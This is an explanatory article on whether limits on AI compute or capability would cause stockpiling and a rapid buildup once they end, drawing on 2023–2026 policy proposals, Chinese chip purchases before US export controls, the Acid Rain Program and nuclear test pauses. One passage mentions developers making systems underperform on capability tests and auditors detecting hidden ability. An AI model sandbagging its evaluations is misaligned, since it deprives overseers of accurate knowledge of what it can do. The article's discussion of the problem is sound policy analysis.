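# Stockpiling and rapid buildup when limits on AI compute or capability expire

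## What a cap limits and how it can end

An AI cap limits the computing power used for artificial intelligence or how capable AI systems may become. Researchers, company employees and legislators have proposed such caps since 2023, mostly to gain time for safety work. One objection is that a cap may only delay progress, which would then arrive all at once. Companies or states under the cap could stockpile chips before it starts, keep building data centres while it lasts, and expand very quickly when it ends.

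Developers train an AI system by running a learning program over large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Serving the finished system to users, called inference, takes similar chips. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for both, and engineers measure it as a stock of hardware or as a number of arithmetic operations. A compute cap limits how much compute an actor may own, or may use for some purpose such as a single training run. A capability cap limits what AI systems may be able to do, regardless of how much compute went into them. Either cap changes behaviour only if it is binding, meaning that it is below what the actor would otherwise have or do.

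The objection contains three claims. Suppose that a law forbids training runs above a certain size from 2028 to 2031. The first claim is that developers would rush to buy chips and start large runs in 2027, before the law took effect. The second is that they would keep adding data centres while the law was in force, because it restricts only the size of a run. The third is that in 2031 they would use all the hardware they had accumulated for training and make several years' progress in a few months. Any of these claims can hold without the others. Developers who had no warning of the law could still add data centres during it, even though they could not have stockpiled beforehand. And a developer with an enormous stock of chips in 2031 might lack the experience needed for very large runs.

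### What a cap can limit

AI progress depends on several inputs, and a cap usually limits one of them. Algorithmic progress, the development of methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, can continue under any kind of compute cap. Which other inputs remain unrestricted depends on what the cap limits.

| What the cap limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|
| Chips that an actor owns | Speed of each chip, power supply, buildings, the factories' capacity to make more |
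| Chip production | Chip designs, use of the chips that already exist |
| Compute per training run | Chips and data centres, number of smaller runs, inference |
| Share of compute spent on research | Total compute, and with it the permitted research |
| Measured capability | Every input, as long as no system exceeds the ceiling |

A cap on the share of compute a company may spend on research doesn't limit the total amount. If the cap is 5% and the company doubles its data centres, it can double its research compute without breaking the rule. Even a cap of zero leaves gaps. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, includes a rule that companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and plans about AI, concedes that companies might generate training data early and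 save it for later, and that human engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

A limit on operations per training run also weakens with time, because algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A capability cap doesn't weaken this way, but it requires a reliable test, and developers have a reason to make their systems underperform on it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

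Restrictions on release hold back AI development less than any cap on training. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such rules can keep a model from customers while its developer trains the next one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which analyzes whether slowing AI now would speed it up later, also distinguishes the two, arguing that insofar as companies learn from training, a stop on deployment alone lets them keep learning how to build stronger systems.

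### How a cap can end

A cap expires when it ends on a date fixed in advance. Everyone under the cap knows the date and can order chips to arrive in time for it. Parties can also agree to lift a cap, typically once they judge that some condition holds, such as a safety method having a good record. In that case, nobody knows the date for certain in advance, though people close to the decision may guess it.

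Withdrawal happens when one party leaves an agreement that the others would have kept. The domestic equivalents are repeal by the legislature and a court ruling that the cap is illegal. AI Impacts suggests that a government might repeal a cap after a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 that convinces it a rival is pulling ahead. In a violation, the cap formally remains in force but someone exceeds it, openly or in secret. Gradual easing raises the limit in steps, so the restrictions don't all end on a single day.

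More than one of these can happen to the same agreement. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026.

AI Impacts argues that a cap on training compute leads to a later surge only if the cap ends suddenly, through reversal or evasion, and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it. A cap that rises slowly enough avoids the sudden end, and so the surge, even if developers could catch up. AI Impacts therefore prefers a gradually rising cap, or safety audits of training runs, to a cap that simply ends after a while.

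### Overhang and breakout

Overhang is the additional capability that actors could quickly gain if a cap no longer held, because they already have the inputs. AI Impacts uses the word in roughly this sense and proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the largest permitted training run used 10^25 operations and a company could quickly do a useful run of 10^27, its overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

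A reader commenting on the AI Impacts analysis uses "overhang" differently, for the gap between training and inference, guessing that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. In this sense, an overhang exists even without a cap, because anyone with enough chips to train a model can run many copies of it. A third sense is "dry tinder", the AI Futures Project's term for inputs, above all compute, that accumulate outside AI development during an international agreement and could fuel a very fast takeoff once it dissolves. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that a race after the agreement collapsed could be much faster and more dangerous than the race it had prevented. This is a stronger claim than that an overhang exists, because developers could leap forward when a cap ends and still only reach the point they would have reached without it.

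Breakout is a secret or sudden move beyond agreed limits, made to gain a lead before others respond. An overhang is a possibility rather than an action, but it makes breakout more rewarding, because a party with chips and methods ready gains more from it than one that must build them first.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

None of the main proposals for AI sets an expiry date for its cap. Most would end the cap when a condition is met, and some don't specify when it would end.

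In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to last at least six months, long enough to develop shared safety protocols and independent oversight. This proposal came closer to a fixed term than the others, but it had no definite end because six months was only a minimum. Developers went on to train systems more powerful than GPT-4.

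In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival, proposed a far more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than about 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stay in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which most compute caps don't cover, and would let people keep using existing AI.

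The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation, accepts more progress and a shorter stop. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* reported. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first locate existing chips and move them, along with all new ones, into data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s they raise a common capability ceiling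 at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and set those systems to work on alignment. In the scenario, the pause ends around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned.

The year is a detail of the story rather than a legal deadline. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, say the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. They also describe a cap-and-trade scheme that limits compute growth to one doubling a year. Compute therefore keeps accumulating under a fixed capability ceiling, which is why the dry-tinder objection applies to this plan in particular.

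Alexander also gives reasons to limit the length of the pause. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous training possible at small, easily hidden sites. The planners also worry about breakout. They estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Assuming that a rival has hidden the rest and is training military AI on them, they calculate that the project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure comes from their own modelling of a technology nobody has built, so it is more useful for understanding their reasoning than for deciding how long a pause can safely last.

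Later the same month, employees of leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which had more than 1,300 signatures according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter sets no cap or time period. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for future use and did not call for a slower pace now. IFP considers "pacing" too vague to serve as policy and proposes a conditional version. Regulators would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, they would give it incentives to move compute and staff into safety work or into wider use of existing AI.

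The AI Futures Project answered the letter in August with four options that the United States could adopt alone:

- **A temporary pause on improving frontier models.** The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. The project treats it as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies might have to devote 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The government would adjust the shares as it measured progress.
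- **A limit on the AI that companies use for AI research.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier would qualify. This ceiling eases by itself, because each new model becomes available for research nine months on.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would hold it below a threshold such as 1% a month.

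The project calls for aggressive pacing to begin by roughly the time companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

How long a purely American cap could last depends on how quickly Chinese developers catch up. The project estimates that they would need about a year if American developers halted, since much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months. On either estimate, the cap would be short, ending when the United States sped up again to stay ahead or when an international agreement replaced it. The project considers dry tinder a smaller problem under such a cap than under a long international agreement.

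### Caps under discussion in late 2026

No government appears to have adopted any of these kinds of cap by early December 2026. The most concrete proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its terms. The House bill generally covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Developers could not train or modify such systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This pause has no fixed end date, and a slow or underfunded department would prolong it. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The House and Senate bills both went to committee, and Sanders intends to revive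 the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Company leaders have proposed milder limits. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This resembles the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, but with a much shorter delay. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI has described limits on intelligence that would rise gradually from the outset as safety techniques improve.

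Governments have agreed to less between themselves. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it might produce a way for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect comprehensive rules. In November the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such an understanding would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not limit compute or capability. Trump has also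 said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

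## Buying and building before a limit takes effect

No AI cap is in force, so the claim that developers would stockpile chips before one took effect rests on reasoning and on what people did before other limits. Economists use the term "announcement effect" for a change in behaviour that happens once people expect a limit but before it takes effect. Some people rush to do what the law will soon forbid, while others begin complying early.

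### When buying early pays

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer expects a ban on buying AI chips from January 2028. It has all the chips it needs for 2027 but will want more in 2028. It could buy the extra chips now and store them. If the ban never comes, it would have done better to wait, because the same money would buy better hardware in 2028.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000 and loses 30% of its value each year as better ones appear. Storage and insurance cost $600 a year, and the money spent on the chip could have earned 10% a year elsewhere. Buying a chip and holding it for a year then costs $33,600 in total. Without a ban, the developer could get the same performance in January 2028 for $21,000, so buying early wastes $12,600.

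With a ban, the chip is worth more than $21,000, because nobody can legally buy another. If scarcity triples its value to $63,000, the developer gains $29,400 by having bought early. Let *p* be the probability of a ban. Buying early pays on average if

*p* × 63,000 + (1 − *p*) × 21,000 > 33,600,

which is true when *p* is above 30%. If scarcity only doubles the chip's value, *p* must be above 60%. The calculation changes quickly for chips that the developer will need later.

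| Years in storage | Total cost | Value without a ban | Probability of a ban needed if scarcity doubles value | Probability needed if scarcity triples value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,600 | $21,000 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | $37,500 | $14,700 | Never pays | 78% |
| 3 | $41,730 | $10,290 | Never pays | Never pays |

On these figures, a developer might well store enough chips for the first year of a ban, but would need to be fairly confident before storing a second year's supply. A third year's supply wouldn't be worth buying.

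Two of the example's assumptions may make stockpiling look less attractive than it is. Old chips lose value mainly because newer ones are better, so they would lose less if nobody could buy the newer ones. The example also assumes the chips sit in a warehouse. A developer that could use them immediately would earn revenue from them, making it much less costly to buy early. If a company is short of compute, outsiders might struggle to distinguish its stockpiling from an ordinary expansion brought forward by a year.

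Prices in China, where US export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips, suggest that scarcity can raise a chip's value more than obsolescence lowers it. The Business Times' *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites one person who said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips at the end of October 2026. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, although the H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. If scarcity raised values that much in the example, a 16% chance of a ban would justify storing chips for a year. But these prices come from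 an unofficial market and also cover the risk and expense of getting round the controls.

### Buying to raise the baseline

A cap may also reward early buying if its designers calculate each party's allowance from a baseline of past holdings or activity. Buyers then have a reason to acquire chips they don't otherwise need.

Suppose two countries own a million AI chips each. They agree to keep no more than 1.6 million between them and to divide this total in proportion to what each owns on a certain day. If neither buys more, each may keep 800,000. If one country buys 500,000 more before that day, its allowance rises to 960,000 and the other's falls to 640,000. If both buy 500,000 more, each may still keep only 800,000, and together they have paid for a million extra chips that they have to give up.

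Obsolescence does less to discourage this kind of buying. If owners may replace old chips with new ones, an allowance earned with a chip bought in 2027 lasts as long as the cap does. The allowance would also grow if a limit like Plan A's one doubling a year applied to each party's own holdings. An extra 100,000 chips at the start would then permit an extra 800,000 after three years.

The choice of baseline date therefore matters a great deal. If the baseline comes from a year before anyone expected the cap, buying more chips now can't raise the baseline, though the chips may still be worth having because they are scarce.

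Short notice and limited supply weaken both motives, because buyers need time to order and install hardware, and factories can't produce several years' worth of chips in a few months. A cap on use removes much of a stockpile's value even when chips are easy to get. If a law forbids large training runs until 2031 but allows anyone to buy chips, a developer that wants them for training in 2031 should buy them shortly before then, so that they aren't years out of date when training starts.

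### Chinese purchases before US export controls

After the US restricted exports of Nvidia's H100 to China in 2022, Nvidia designed a weaker version, the H800, for the Chinese market. When the US tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover the H800, Nvidia replaced it with the still weaker H20. By early 2025, Chinese technology companies had good reason to expect that the US would restrict the H20 too.

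Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion in New AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia's total sales in China over the previous financial year were about $17 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) overstates the increase when it concludes that purchases quadrupled from that year's quarterly average of about $4.3 billion. It compares completed sales with orders, some of which Nvidia never filled.

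Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for a possible curb. They asked Nvidia for around a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible and ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth by April, when the US government announced that H20 exports would need a licence.

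Some of the orders may not have been stockpiling. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released inexpensive models that many companies wanted to run, and The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* cites an earlier Reuters report that attributed the surge in H20 orders to this demand. Tencent, for instance, started adding DeepSeek's models to its messaging app WeChat in February. But demand for DeepSeek doesn't fully explain why companies wanted a year's supply at once. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major company in the sector had been stockpiling H20s because they expected a curb. Both motives probably contributed to the orders, but the published figures don't show how much each mattered.

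The stockpile seems to have been useful, at least at first. A supplier met ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business after the April curb, and one of its executives found them calm and still planning to build more data centres that year. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still depended on H100s and H800s bought earlier, and that running out could seriously hinder training advanced models. Chips bought before the earlier restrictions had stayed valuable for years, longer than the storage example suggests.

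In January 2025 the Biden administration issued another measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to apply that May and would have extended controls on advanced chips to much of the world. Tom's Hardware linked the surge in orders to the rule but cited no buyers who gave it as their reason. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). If some companies ordered chips because of the rule, they were preparing for a limit that never took effect. They may still have been right to order, since in the example a 30% chance of a ban can be enough to justify buying early.

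Before the end of 2025, the Trump administration reversed the April curb and decided to let Nvidia ship the H20 to China again. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from using the chip. In September, its internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel their orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report relayed in NDTV Profit's *China Orders Firms To Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says*. Several of the companies had planned to order tens of thousands. Companies that want to stockpile chips may therefore be stopped by their own government.

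A later rush was for rented computing power. Chinese companies could legally use advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but the US House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the government restrict this. In November an allegation of Chinese spying, which China denied, made tighter rules look more likely. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies contacted overseas data-centre operators about reserving capacity, and that a large cloud provider discussed doing the same. Traders inside China began stockpiling restricted chips, fearing a crackdown on smuggling. The report, which relies on unnamed sources, is evidence that people wanted to act early, but it doesn't say how much they obtained.

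The report appeared on 12 November. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, filed a new rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect three days later. Three days' formal notice leaves almost no time to build or install anything, but companies could follow the bill in Congress from January and guess what was coming.

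The new rule also reduced the value of any capacity they had reserved. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a specified amount of computing power. Chips already installed can also become subject to the rule if their owner starts using them for this purpose, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company that had reserved capacity on 12 November could therefore find a week later that the data centre needed a licence to provide it.

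Limited supply restricts stockpiling even when the law allows it. In October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complied with the controls, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million. Nvidia had indicated that it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said Nvidia's partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Customers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they want. Order figures are therefore a poor measure of how much hardware a buyer will have when a limit begins.

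### How an agreed limit would differ

A company that expects chips to become scarce compares the cost of buying them now with the value of having them later, whether the limit is an agreed cap or an export control that one country imposes on another. The events of 2025 are good evidence that large AI companies do this and can place orders worth billions of dollars as a result.

However, export controls don't reward a larger baseline. The US gave Chinese companies no allowance based on the number of chips they already owned. The purchases of 2025 therefore can't be used to estimate how much companies or governments would buy if their holdings on a certain day determined how much they could keep. An agreement with such a rule could produce a larger rush than any so far.

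The restricted country can also look for other suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers responded to the November 2026 rule by working with domestic semiconductor suppliers and developing key technologies themselves. Tom's Hardware puts China's total supply of home-designed AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand for well over five million. A cap that China had accepted would presumably cover its own chips as well as Nvidia's. Buyers would then have fewer alternatives, so each stockpiled chip would be worth more to them.

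A Chinese company that bought H20s before April 2025 could go on using them as it liked. The main proposals for an international agreement, Plan A and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would let inspectors see such stockpiles and would restrict their use. A stockpile would therefore offer much less advantage while the agreement lasts.

Governments would also have a different role under a negotiated agreement than under an export control, which takes effect without the consent of the targeted country and gives its government little reason to help enforce it. A government negotiating an agreement could order its companies to stop buying, as the Chinese regulator did in 2025 for its own reasons. It could also encourage them to buy more to improve its position before the count. Its preference would depend largely on the baseline rule.

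### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) measured the effect of announcing a limit on pollution from American power stations before it applied. The Acid Rain Program capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, which coal produces when it burns. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in November 1990, but the cap did not apply to the oldest and dirtiest plants until January 1995. Coal producers and power companies therefore had four years to react.

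The "green paradox" of the title is the theory that a future restriction on a fuel can increase pollution now. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later try to sell more before the restriction starts. Their extra supply lowers the price, so power plants burn more. The effect should be strongest for high-sulphur coal, because the cap would make it the hardest to sell.

Di Maria and colleagues tested this with monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared plants that would come under the cap in 1995 with plants in the same states that already had to meet federal sulphur standards. If the announcement had caused a rush, the plants awaiting the cap should have increased their coal use more than the others. Coal use in the two groups followed similar trends before the announcement, which makes the comparison more credible.

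Prices moved as the theory predicts. Coal bought on the open market, outside long-term contracts, cost about 9% less in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. The 9% figure is less certain than the results on coal use because it compares years without a comparison group of unaffected plants, so other changes around 1990 could have contributed.

Cheaper coal did not lead the plants awaiting the cap to buy significantly more coal overall, compared with the other group. The exception was plants that obtained more than 40% of their coal on the open market, whose purchases rose by roughly 14% to 17% relative to other plants awaiting the cap. The plants awaiting the cap had started buying cleaner coal on the open market by 1991, four years before they had to, rather than switching to dirtier coal. This shift was greater in states where regulators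 required advance approval of each plant's plan for meeting the cap.

Most plants could do little to respond because they ran close to full capacity almost all the time and bought most of their coal under contracts that averaged around ten years. Enlarging an old plant for four years of cheaper coal would have made little sense. Di Maria and colleagues warn that the paradox could still appear where fuel users are freer to respond and the delay before a policy takes effect is longer.

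The programme also gave plants no reason to inflate their baselines. Their emission allowances depended on the fuel they had used in 1985–1987, several years before the law passed, so burning more coal in 1992 would not have increased them. And because the cap applied to emissions, a plant that stockpiled coal in 1994 still needed allowances to burn it in 1995.

In the theory that the study tested, coal sellers fear losing future customers, so they sell early and the price falls. Chips are harder to compare because buyers would be the ones rushing before a limit. They would fear losing future supplies and compete for what is available, so the price is more likely to rise. The study is therefore better evidence about what restrains an announcement effect than about how large one would be for AI. It shows most clearly that long contracts and fully used capacity can prevent a rush even when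 people have an incentive to act early. AI developers have similar constraints in the short run, since a company without spare electricity or data centre space can't use extra chips immediately, but it could add both with several years' notice.

### What developers could store besides chips

A rule that stops developers from buying chips early could lead them to stockpile something else, such as training data, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Before a pause began, while this use of compute was still legal, a company could run its existing models on many problems, grade the answers and save the best ones to train a later model. Data takes up little space and doesn't wear out, although examples from today's models may be less useful for training a much stronger one.

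Companies might even get others to do this work during a pause. An outside firm could pay to use a company's model, produce and grade training examples with it, and send the examples back. Formally, the company would only be serving a customer. The AI Futures Project raises this problem with its own proposal to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers, and suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. That would prevent this workaround during the limit, but it wouldn't cover data that a company had generated for itself beforehand.

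Developers also have a reason to finish training models before a limit takes effect. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a developer could keep using a model from a very large training run completed the day before the treaty took effect. This would give it a strong reason to rush, as governments did with nuclear tests before a ban. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait before companies may use a new model for AI research creates a weaker incentive to hurry, because finishing a model sooner starts the wait sooner.

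Governments planning further ahead might prefer to buy chipmaking machines, because a factory can use them to make better chips as designs improve, while stored chips fall behind newer ones. Separate US controls already limit China's access to the foreign equipment needed for the most advanced chips, which is one reason its chipmakers struggle to match Nvidia. A cap that counted only finished chips would not stop a country from buying these machines before the cap took effect and continuing to install them afterwards.

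## Nuclear tests before and after test bans

Governments have limited nuclear testing several times. The pause from 1958 to 1961 is the clearest example of countries rushing to test before a limit began and testing heavily after it ended. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing by early November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

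### The rush before the pause

In March 1958, just after finishing a long series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would suspend testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The United States was about to begin Hardtack, a test series in the Pacific. The weapons laboratories and the military realised that this might be their last chance and rushed to add tests, according to *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official U.S. Department of Energy history of the Nevada test site.

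On 22 August President Eisenhower announced a one-year halt from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. That left ten weeks for the laboratories, which had been preparing 14 tests in Nevada, starting in October. Six days after the announcement the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the testing, asked for 16, and its chairman went back to Eisenhower five more times to revise the list. The series, now called Hardtack II, began on 12 September and reached 37 tests in fifty days. On each of two days in October, crews fired four. Weather delayed one more test throughout 31 October while the bomb hung from a balloon, and crews cancelled it at midnight.

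Nearly all these explosions were small. The yields listed in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) add up to about 46 kilotons for Hardtack II (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), or three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A single Pacific test that July had released 9,300 kilotons. Eighteen of the 37 Hardtack II tests were safety experiments, which checked that a weapon would not produce a nuclear explosion by accident. Ten weeks was enough time to add many small tests at a working site, but the United States held its large tests in the Pacific, where it had finished testing for the year before Eisenhower spoke.

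The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, counts 34 Soviet tests in 1958, up from 16 the year before. Some of the 34 came before the March suspension, so the annual total doesn't show how many tests the Soviet Union rushed to complete before the deadline. The Department of Energy's history describes a "mad rush" at the end. The Soviet Union conducted two tests after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November.

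| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The American figures leave out two joint tests with Britain in 1962.

### Preparations during the pause

The pause hardly hindered American weapon designers at first. The testing crews were exhausted, and the 1958 tests had produced enough data to keep scientists busy for at least a year or two. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the Nevada site ready to resume full-scale testing within 90 days. Workers dug new tunnels and shafts for underground tests, and the contractors, weather forecasters and radiation safety teams stayed on.

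Scientists also did experiments that came close to the limit. Data from Hardtack II suggested that four types of weapon might not be safe in an accident. To investigate, the Los Alamos laboratory proposed setting off weapon assemblies with so little nuclear material that they would release almost no nuclear energy. Eisenhower decided that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test", and Los Alamos carried out 35 of them from early 1960. In most of them, the nuclear energy released was less than the energy from a thousandth of a pound of high explosive.

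The United States did less to stay ready for atmospheric tests. The Air Force disbanded its atmospheric testing group on 16 August 1961, two weeks before Soviet testing resumed.

The Geneva talks had gone badly by then. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over inspections, and American scientists had concluded from the Hardtack II data that the planned network of detection posts would be inadequate. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the voluntary moratorium would expire two days later. He said the United States would then be free to test, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Nuclear Weapon Archive records that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged on 3 January 1960 not to test unless the Western nations did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb that February.

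After the one-year pause in testing formally expired, it continued with no end date, based on separate promises by the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither country tested for another 20 months. Testing surged when the Soviet Union abandoned its promise, on a date that only its own government knew in advance.

### The surge of 1961 and 1962

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, the Soviet Union conducted fifty atmospheric tests in sixty days, with a greater total yield than all previous test series by all countries combined. The largest bomb released about 50 megatons. No Soviet test before this series had exceeded three megatons.

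President Kennedy had allowed preliminary planning for new tests in June. On 5 September he announced that the United States would resume underground testing, and ten days later it exploded a 2.6-kiloton device in a Nevada tunnel. Digging during the pause had helped it resume so quickly. Atmospheric tests took much longer to resume. Kennedy approved a Pacific series, Operation Dominic, only in March 1962, and its first explosion came on 25 April, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Some of that delay was political, because Kennedy had at first promised tests without fallout. Dominic eventually included 36 tests, the largest of which yielded 8.3 megatons.

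### Deferred tests, secret preparation and Berlin

The United States conducted 183 nuclear tests from 1958 to 1962, close to the 187 or so it would have conducted if testing had grown steadily from 32 tests in 1957 to 43 in 1963. The total is consistent with the laboratories simply moving tests to before or after the pause. But it doesn't prove that they were only catching up, because the Soviet series also put pressure on Kennedy to test more.

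Another explanation, from a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, is that the United States conducted so many tests because it anticipated the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. If so, the surge after one limit ended was partly a rush to test before the next began. This could help explain Dominic, but it is less convincing for the other 60 American tests in 1962, because nearly all of them were underground and would have remained legal under the treaty.

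The number of Soviet tests rose more sharply. The Soviet Union conducted 138 tests between September 1961 and the end of 1962, about 117 more than it would have at its 1957 rate of 16 a year. At that rate, the 34-month pause had prevented about 45 tests, so catching up would account for roughly two-fifths of the extra tests. If the normal rate was instead 34 a year, as in 1958, catching up could account for all of them, but the approaching deadline had inflated the 1958 total.

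Total yield, however, rose far more than deferred tests can explain. *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, a table of totals for five-year periods, lists about 24 megatons for 1956–1960 and 230 megatons for 1961–1965. The 24 megatons came from the 34 months before the pause. The pause lasted equally long, so deferred tests on the old scale would have added only another 24 megatons, about a tenth of the 1961–1965 total. The rest came from more tests and, above all, much larger bombs.

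The Soviet Union could carry out its test series so quickly because it had prepared in secret. No country could have organised fifty atmospheric tests in the two days between the announcement and the first explosion. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted in Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled that Khrushchev had told weapons scientists of the decision in July, so preparations lasted at least seven weeks and probably longer.

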